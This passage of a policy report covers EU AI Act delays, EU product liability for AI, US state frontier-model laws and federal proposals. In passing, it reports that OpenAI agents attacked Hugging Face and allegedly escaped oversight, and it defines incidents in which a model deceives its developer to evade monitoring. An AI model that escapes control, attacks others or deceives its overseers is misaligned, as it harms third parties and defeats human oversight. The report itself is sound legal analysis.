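Businesses had worried about the August date because standards and guidelines were missing, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Without a harmonised standard, the recruitment agency would have to decide for itself how accurate its rankings must be and how to check its data for bias, and it might have to redo the work once the standard appeared. The same argument could support an even longer delay, because when the first standard came out, makers of Annex III systems had about 14 months left and most of the technical detail they needed did not yet exist.

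Nine civil society groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, opposed the whole law. In their joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they argue that when guidance was late, the EU should have provided it and funded the authorities. In their view, the delay leaves people unprotected in areas such as work, policing and migration, while companies still have to prepare. They also object that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and provided no robust impact assessment.

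Both sides agree that companies lacked guidance, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences of the institutions' delay. Postponing the rules spares companies from having to guess what the rules require, but people such as job applicants must wait 16 months longer for protection against a faulty or biased ranking tool.

EDRi and its partners also warn that the delay rewards companies for launching early. A high-risk system on the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the high-risk requirements unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The AI Act already contained this exemption, but the AI Omnibus moved the cut-off date and clarified that one unit on the market is enough to qualify. If the agency lawfully sells a single copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements. Providers and deployers of systems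 intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

This incentive is probably weaker for tools built on frontier models than for other software. Developers replace their models often and withdraw old ones, so the agency would eventually have to switch to a new model. If a regulator regarded the switch as a significant change in design, the exemption would end. The AI Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change.

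The groups also object to the treatment of industrial AI, saying that pressure from industry and the German government led legislators to move machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must now write similar requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. Whether workers lose protection depends largely on how closely those requirements match the Act's.

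### How far companies can rely on the dates

The original August deadline remained law until late July 2026. An agency that stopped preparing when the Commission proposed the delay risked being unready if Parliament and the Council did not agree in time, and they finished less than a week before the deadline. Agencies that had prepared for August spent the money 16 months early, but most of that spending was still needed. White & Case concludes that the extension does not materially reduce the work required.

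The AI Omnibus also added a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, only a little over four months after the law was published. The Act now bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

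The new high-risk dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. The European Parliament and Council of the EU told the Commission to have the supporting material in place in time, partly to avoid further delays. If it doesn't, companies can make the same case for postponement that succeeded in 2026. EDRi and its partners fear that implementation has become "a de facto second legislative arena". Companies that expect another delay also have less reason to prepare, and could then cite their lack of preparation as a reason to grant one.

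Deadlines for developers of frontier models have been more reliable. The AI Omnibus did not postpone their duties (Steptoe, 2026), and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule. These models also lacked harmonised standards, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. But developers had the Code of Practice to work from, which probably made it harder to argue that they could not know what the law required.

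## Who pays for harm caused by AI in the EU?

If a defective AI product injures someone in the EU, the companies that made it must pay even if they were careful. From December 9, 2026, the new Product Liability Directive expressly applies this strict liability to software and AI. The directive also covers damage to private property and private data. People who only lose money must rely on national law, where they usually have to prove a breach of contract or negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed making such negligence claims easier but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

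### When an AI product is defective

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that left the meaning of "product" uncertain for new technologies. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't mention AI models separately, but a model built into an app fits the definition of a component, which can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible".

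A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and misuses, who its intended users are, how secure it is, and whether it can learn after sale. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Releasing a better version doesn't in itself make the old one defective, which matters to developers that replace their models every few months.

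Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. Control lasts as long as they can supply updates, so a developer that hosts its own model will rarely be able to use the defence.

Another defence is more promising for frontier developers. A company does not have to pay if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. This might protect the developer of a model that behaves in a new and unforeseen way. It would not help much with false medical advice, because developers have long known that models generate false information. Member states can exclude this defence. Finland will continue to do so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026),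 a survey of all 27 member states by the law firm Reed Smith.

The directive exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product, the business is liable for defects in that software instead of the original developer. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights and also sells access to the model. The exemption is also meant for software whose licence lets anyone use, change and share it, so a model with a more restrictive licence may not qualify.

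The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. (The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from December 9.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless an update or continued learning modifies them substantially. Putting a new frontier model into an old chatbot may therefore bring the chatbot under the new rules, depending on how much the new model changes the chatbot's purpose and risks.

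### A medical chatbot injures a patient

Suppose a company sells a health app with a chatbot that runs on another company's frontier model. A patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can also take a common painkiller. The chatbot wrongly tells her it is safe, and she suffers internal bleeding. She must prove that she was injured, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused her injury.

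The app maker might first argue that it supplied only information. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product and the rules should not apply to the content of media files or e-books, so a mistake in a medical e-book would fall outside the directive. The patient can reply that her claim concerns the software that produced the answer, and software can cause damage "through its execution", according to the same recital. Her argument seems stronger, because nobody wrote the answer in advance. Whether her claim concerns information or software could decide the case, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot.

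She must then show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The app maker may argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so a court would have to decide how reliable a product sold for health questions should be. The court would probably expect this app to be more reliable than a general chatbot.

Once the patient has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the app maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results and records of similar mistakes. The court can also require the app maker to present the evidence in a form she can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

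The European Union's text also requires courts to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The directive gives an exploding glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. A plausible but wrong answer from an AI system is a less obvious malfunction, although advice to take a lethal dose might qualify.

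If the patient proves a defect, or the court presumes one, she may not have to prove causation. The court must presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect. Bleeding is a typical result of wrongly approving this combination of drugs, but she would still need evidence that she took the painkiller.

Another presumption helps the patient if the technology still causes her "excessive difficulties" in proving her case after the company has disclosed its evidence. She then only has to show that a defect is likely, that it likely caused her injury, or both, depending on what she cannot prove. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. This will probably be the most useful presumption in AI cases, because even the developer may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a log showing that she took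 the painkiller before she asked.

The court may reduce her compensation if she was careless herself, for example by ignoring a clear instruction to ask a pharmacist. But it cannot reduce the company's liability just because someone else also contributed to the harm. In the hospital attack described at the start of this report, if the AI model was defective and the defect helped cause a patient's injury, the intruder's crime would not reduce what the developer owed.

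### Whether the patient can sue the app maker, the model's developer or both

The patient can sue both companies if a defect in the model made the app defective. Each is then liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.

The developer has a defence if the problem came from the app's design, for example if the app maker instructed the chatbot never to send users to a doctor or removed a check for dangerous drug combinations. An app maker that substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The developer may then be able to show that the defect did not exist when it supplied the model.

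Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude or limit liability to the patient. The developer could still point to a ban on medical use as evidence that the app maker caused the problem. That argument would be weak if the developer knew about the app and kept supplying the model.

If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The definition of a representative is broad and may include the representative that a non-EU developer must appoint under the AI Act. That representative could then owe compensation for a model it did not help build.

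The patient has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Her right to sue also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period.

### Whether a breach of the AI Act helps the patient

The AI Act does not give victims a general right to compensation. Its fines punish companies without compensating victims, as Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Tech Policy Press (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). A breach of the Act can still help a victim claim under the Product Liability Directive if it leads a court to presume that the product was defective. For that to happen, the Act would have to count as a product safety law,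 and the duty breached would have to protect against the kind of harm the victim suffered.

Breaches of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are the most likely to support the presumption. The directive gives the example of a product that lacks the logging required by law, and high-risk systems must keep logs. If the health app is a high-risk medical device, a breach of the Act's accuracy requirement should also support the presumption. But the AI Omnibus delayed these requirements for medical devices until August 2028, so to use the presumption, a patient injured before then would have to show a breach of another safety law, such as the EU's rules on medical devices.

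The patient would find it harder to rely on the duties of frontier developers. A missing copyright policy has no connection to her bleeding. Article 55 concerns systemic risks, so a failure to test a model for hacking ability might matter after an attack on a hospital but is unlikely to matter after one wrong answer about painkillers. A company that breaks a promise in the voluntary Code of Practice does not automatically breach a mandatory requirement.

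An official recall also counts as evidence of a defect, but it does not create a presumption of one. Complying with the AI Act is a defence only if compliance itself caused the defect.

### Which countries have adopted the new rules

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the directive's rules. Only three had finished by August, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament was due to vote on October 8 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (governing coalition press release, 2026, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Austria will almost certainly be late. As of December 4, its government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

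| Latest known stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by August 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft law since August, but no bill in parliament by December 4 | Austria |
| First steps but no published draft in August 2026 | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
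| No known public progress in August 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the countries with drafts may have adopted them since August. The Netherlands and Slovakia were, like Germany, already well advanced.

A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read software or the new presumptions into the old law. For a while, the same chatbot error could therefore lead to a much stronger claim in Germany than in Austria.

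National laws may also differ after adoption, although the directive generally forbids stricter or weaker rules. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for victims to benefit from that presumption. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive allows this wording.

### If the patient only loses money

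Now suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the patient that her insurer will pay for a private operation. The operation goes well, but she owes €15,000. She has no claim under the directive, because pure economic loss does not trigger liability. If she had lost €15,000 in wages because of the bleeding, she could recover the money, because that loss would have resulted from her injury.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
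|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Lost wages and medical costs from that injury | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | Only if national law compensates it |
| Damage to property used at least partly for private purposes | Yes |
| Lost data | Only if the victim does not use it for work and suffers a loss |
| Financial loss without any of the harms above | No |
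| Discrimination or a privacy breach alone | No |
| A company's own losses | No |

The patient's options now depend on the country. She may have a contract claim against the app maker, but probably has no contract with the model's developer. To sue the developer, she would normally have to prove, without the directive's presumptions, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss. The directive's ban on excluding liability does not cover these claims either, so a company can try to exclude them in its terms, subject to national law and consumer protection rules. Some companies already leave such losses to the customer, as JPMorgan does for those caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

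### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims bring fault-based claims, as Baker McKenzie explains. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The patient with the €15,000 bill might have found it easier to prove causation, but she would still have had to prove fault. National law would still have decided whether she could recover a purely financial loss.

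Lawmakers paused work on the proposed AI Liability Directive until they had adopted the AI Act (European Parliament's *AI liability directive*). In September 2024 the Parliament's research service recommended a broader law that included strict liability (Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*). In February 2025 the Commission instead announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela later told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were reluctant.

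The Parliament was divided too. Its internal market committee called the proposal premature and said it duplicated existing laws (BABL AI, *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, 2025). Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on it, argued that one EU law could be simpler for companies than 27 national ones (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). He and Benifei, a Socialist, asked the Commission to revive the proposal. But in December 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

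Incidents involving AI agents in summer 2026 reopened the argument over AI liability. In a debate on October 22, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen had also said that the AI Act was enough to deal with risks from autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The debate did not lead to a new Commission proposal.

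The Product Liability Directive already treats the makers of chatbots and phone chargers alike when their products injure someone. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a charger that explodes in someone's house, but the attack on Hugging Face is a clearer example of harm the directive does not cover. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and OpenAI could also argue that it had not put the agent on the market. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development. Reviving the 2022 proposal would do less, because a victim like Hugging Face would still have to prove that the developer was at fault.

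Opponents have a reasonable case for waiting, because no court has yet applied the new Product Liability Directive and its presumptions may solve many of the problems of proof. But waiting for rulings will teach legislators little about financial losses, discrimination or harm to businesses, which the directive does not cover. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, proposes a separate regime for high-risk AI that makes a single operator responsible. Victims would know whom to sue, but legislators would first have to choose between the model's developer, the app maker and the business that uses the app.

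## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, regulate frontier developers. They require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report the most serious incidents. None of the three laws requires official approval to release a model or limits how dangerous a model may be.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The table draws on the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

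| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 training operations; "large" developers have revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| Safety framework | Large developers, since January 2026 | Large developers, from January 2027 | Large developers, from January 2028 |
| Release report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
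| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; employees can sue | No provision | Ban on retaliation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services supervises | Attorney general; the state's emergency management agency supervises |

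### How stricter bills became disclosure laws

California's legislature first passed a much tougher bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", hire an independent auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for anything risky. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed a year later. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". It kept the old bill's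 threshold of 10^26 operations, despite the governor's objection, but dropped the duty of care, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the audit and the damages.

New York's law changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but had already agreed with legislators to change it, because its obligations were too broad and not specific enough. The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removed that ban. They also brought the act close to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

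### What developers must publish

A safety framework must cover ten topics, which are nearly identical in the three states. The most important topics deal with the decision to release a model. A large developer must explain how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before it releases the model or uses it extensively within the company. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights from theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The remaining topics are technical standards, internal governance and updates to the framework.

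The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.

Developers must publish a release report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to give only a website, a contact method, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. This duty should rarely delay a launch, because developers can include the information in the system card, a technical report that most already publish with a new model.

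From January 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarise the risk assessments they made under their safety frameworks, but it doesn't require the frameworks themselves until 2028. This gap should matter little in practice, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

Large developers must also send state officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule, but in New York the supervising office has to agree to it.

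New York and Illinois also require large developers to register before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state. Developers must file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of supervision. Registration is not a licence, because neither law mentions a power to reject a complete statement.

### Which incidents developers must report

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" as one of four events:

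- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

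The injury requirement excludes some events officials would probably want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, none of these laws would require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may not have been reportable either. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. But the attack is not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. It was therefore probably reportable only under the fourth category, which would apply if the agents deceived OpenAI itself and their conduct showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

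California requires developers to report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a long internal inquiry does not postpone the deadline. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

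The public won't see these reports, which are exempt from the states' freedom of information laws. Each state will instead publish a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### Who can go to court

In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and victims have no right to sue over a breach. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out such suits, while California's doesn't provide for them.

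The exception is for whistleblowers in California, where the act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them shows that reporting a danger contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. A developer's other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

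Illinois bans the same kind of retaliation but omits California's rules on proof and legal fees. It also extends its general Whistleblower Act to employees who report violations of SB 315. In both states, large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for concerns and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

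### What the Illinois auditor checks

California's SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to verify what the company publishes, although three leaders of Newsom's expert group praised it as a step towards "trust but verify", according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025). Illinois is the first state to require outside verification, through the yearly audit.

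The auditor examines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Since that section requires a developer to follow its own framework, the auditor must examine what the developer did as well as what it wrote. The audit report must describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and name the people who carried out the audit.

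The law does not require the auditor to test a model or decide whether it is safe. A developer that followed its own framework could pass its audit even if its model were dangerous. The audit also does not cover the separate duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, except where the framework includes them.

The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the audit provisions, even the attorney general is entitled only to a redacted version, although the state could probably obtain the rest in an investigation or lawsuit.

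The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, and the law doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the same developer other services.

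Companies also pay for their own financial audits, but after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Illinois has no equivalent for AI auditors. It requires "demonstrated competence" but does not license auditors or have an official approve the developer's choice. Few organisations have experience with the safety of frontier models, and some of them already work for the developers. Outsiders should at least be able to compare audits, because the auditors are named and the reports are published.

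### Whether thin documents are enough

A developer could comply with much of these laws through paperwork alone, because it chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards and no official has to approve them. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, which should make a vague framework harder to defend there.

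Supporters can reply that publication turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company skips a test, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The company also breaks the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Before SB 53, a company could usually abandon such a promise with little legal risk.

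This makes the laws most effective against companies that have already made specific promises, and gives every company a reason to promise less. A framework under which the developer "may consult outside experts where appropriate" is almost impossible to breach. Customers, investors and journalists can criticise a weak framework, and an Illinois auditor can recommend better procedures, but none of them can force the company to strengthen it.

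The penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. The maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. For one with $20 billion in revenue it is 0.005%, compared with up to 3% under the EU AI Act. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could drive customers away. Still, a fine of this size would not by itself persuade a leading developer to delay an important launch.

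### One standard or three

The overlap between the laws is deliberate. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 as part of a push for a state-led national framework, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging from the three states. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), see the Illinois law as an addition to a "patchwork" of state rules.

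For frontier developers, the first description is closer to the truth at present. A company can meet the strictest version of each main duty by writing one framework detailed enough for New York, adopting the 72-hour deadline everywhere and hiring one auditor. People in the other 47 states can also read the framework and the audit summary, because the company publishes them online. It must still register and pay fees in two states and send incident reports to separate offices, but these are minor burdens for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

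The laws could still diverge. New York's supervising office can write binding rules and consider further reporting requirements, a broad power that California did not give its agency. Other states may copy the common model and add duties, as Illinois did with its audit requirement. Congress could also override all three laws.

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. He has instead pursued OpenAI mainly under older laws. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with California law.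 Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a company's own framework. The unfair competition law has no such limit, so it is probably easier to use here. It also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could argue a breach of SB 53 in the same case.

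The suit suggests that meeting SB 53's requirements will not protect developers from state action over an incident. The changes the state is seeking could affect OpenAI's launches more than a $1 million penalty would.

### Colorado's separate law

Colorado regulates the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models. Its 2024 act would have required reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk systems, as well as yearly impact assessments. The state repealed the act before it took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, SB 26-189, keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $20,000 per violation.

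The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" such decisions, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2026, a lawsuit by xAI could still have delayed that date (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The law poses less risk to a frontier developer that only supplies a general model than to a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants.

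## What would a federal US law require, and would it override the states?

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and report serious incidents. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override most of the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Rival proposals would have the government test models itself, or would let states add stricter rules. Until one of them passes, federal policy rests mainly on presidential orders.

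### What the president has ordered

President Trump's order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. To defeat a state law, the department must persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. No federal statute covers frontier safety, so the department would have little basis for claiming that California's SB 53 conflicts with one. It would probably have to argue instead that such laws burden trade between states or force companies to speak.

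Despite the threat, states were regulating AI more and more six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois adopted its frontier law the following month.

In June 2026, a second order called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, as Bullock explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

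Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks Congress should replace this improvised approach. His main example is an export-control order that in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model in June. He argues that the government used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

### The proposals before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment in June. The draft was nearly 300 pages long and also covered subjects such as schools and labour statistics. After seven weeks of comments, they turned its frontier AI provisions into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925.

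| Proposal | Who must do what | Who supervises and enforces | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Large frontier developers: safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, licensed verification | CAISI; US and state attorneys general | None in the sponsors' FAQ | Overrides laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, for three years |
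| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | All frontier developers: release and incident reports. Large ones: frameworks and audits. Very large ones: licensed verification | A new under secretary of commerce; US and state attorneys general | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary | Overrides rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Senate talks (reported September 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models: reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks | The commerce secretary, with government auditors | Yes, with a right to challenge it in federal court | Blocks state laws on certain risks |
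| SAFE AI Act (outline, November 2026) | Frontier developers: frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | The federal government, with civil penalties | Emergency power over dangerous models | States can adopt stronger rules |

The Senate talks involve Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the lead Democratic negotiator. They are discussing a "duty of care" that would make companies design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), but it was unclear what would count as reasonable. AI companies and advocacy groups had commented on a draft, Semafor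 reported, but the negotiators had not released it by mid-September.

California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar duty of care. The Senate version would go further than any frontier AI law now in force in the US, because a company could break it by taking too few precautions even if it kept every promise in its framework.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and were still seeking advice on the text. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

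Two bills each focus on a single power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

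A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

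### What the FRONTIER Act adds to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold as the states, 10^26 training operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards it. The version introduced in July, before Trahan put forward a revision in November, adds two tests of size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

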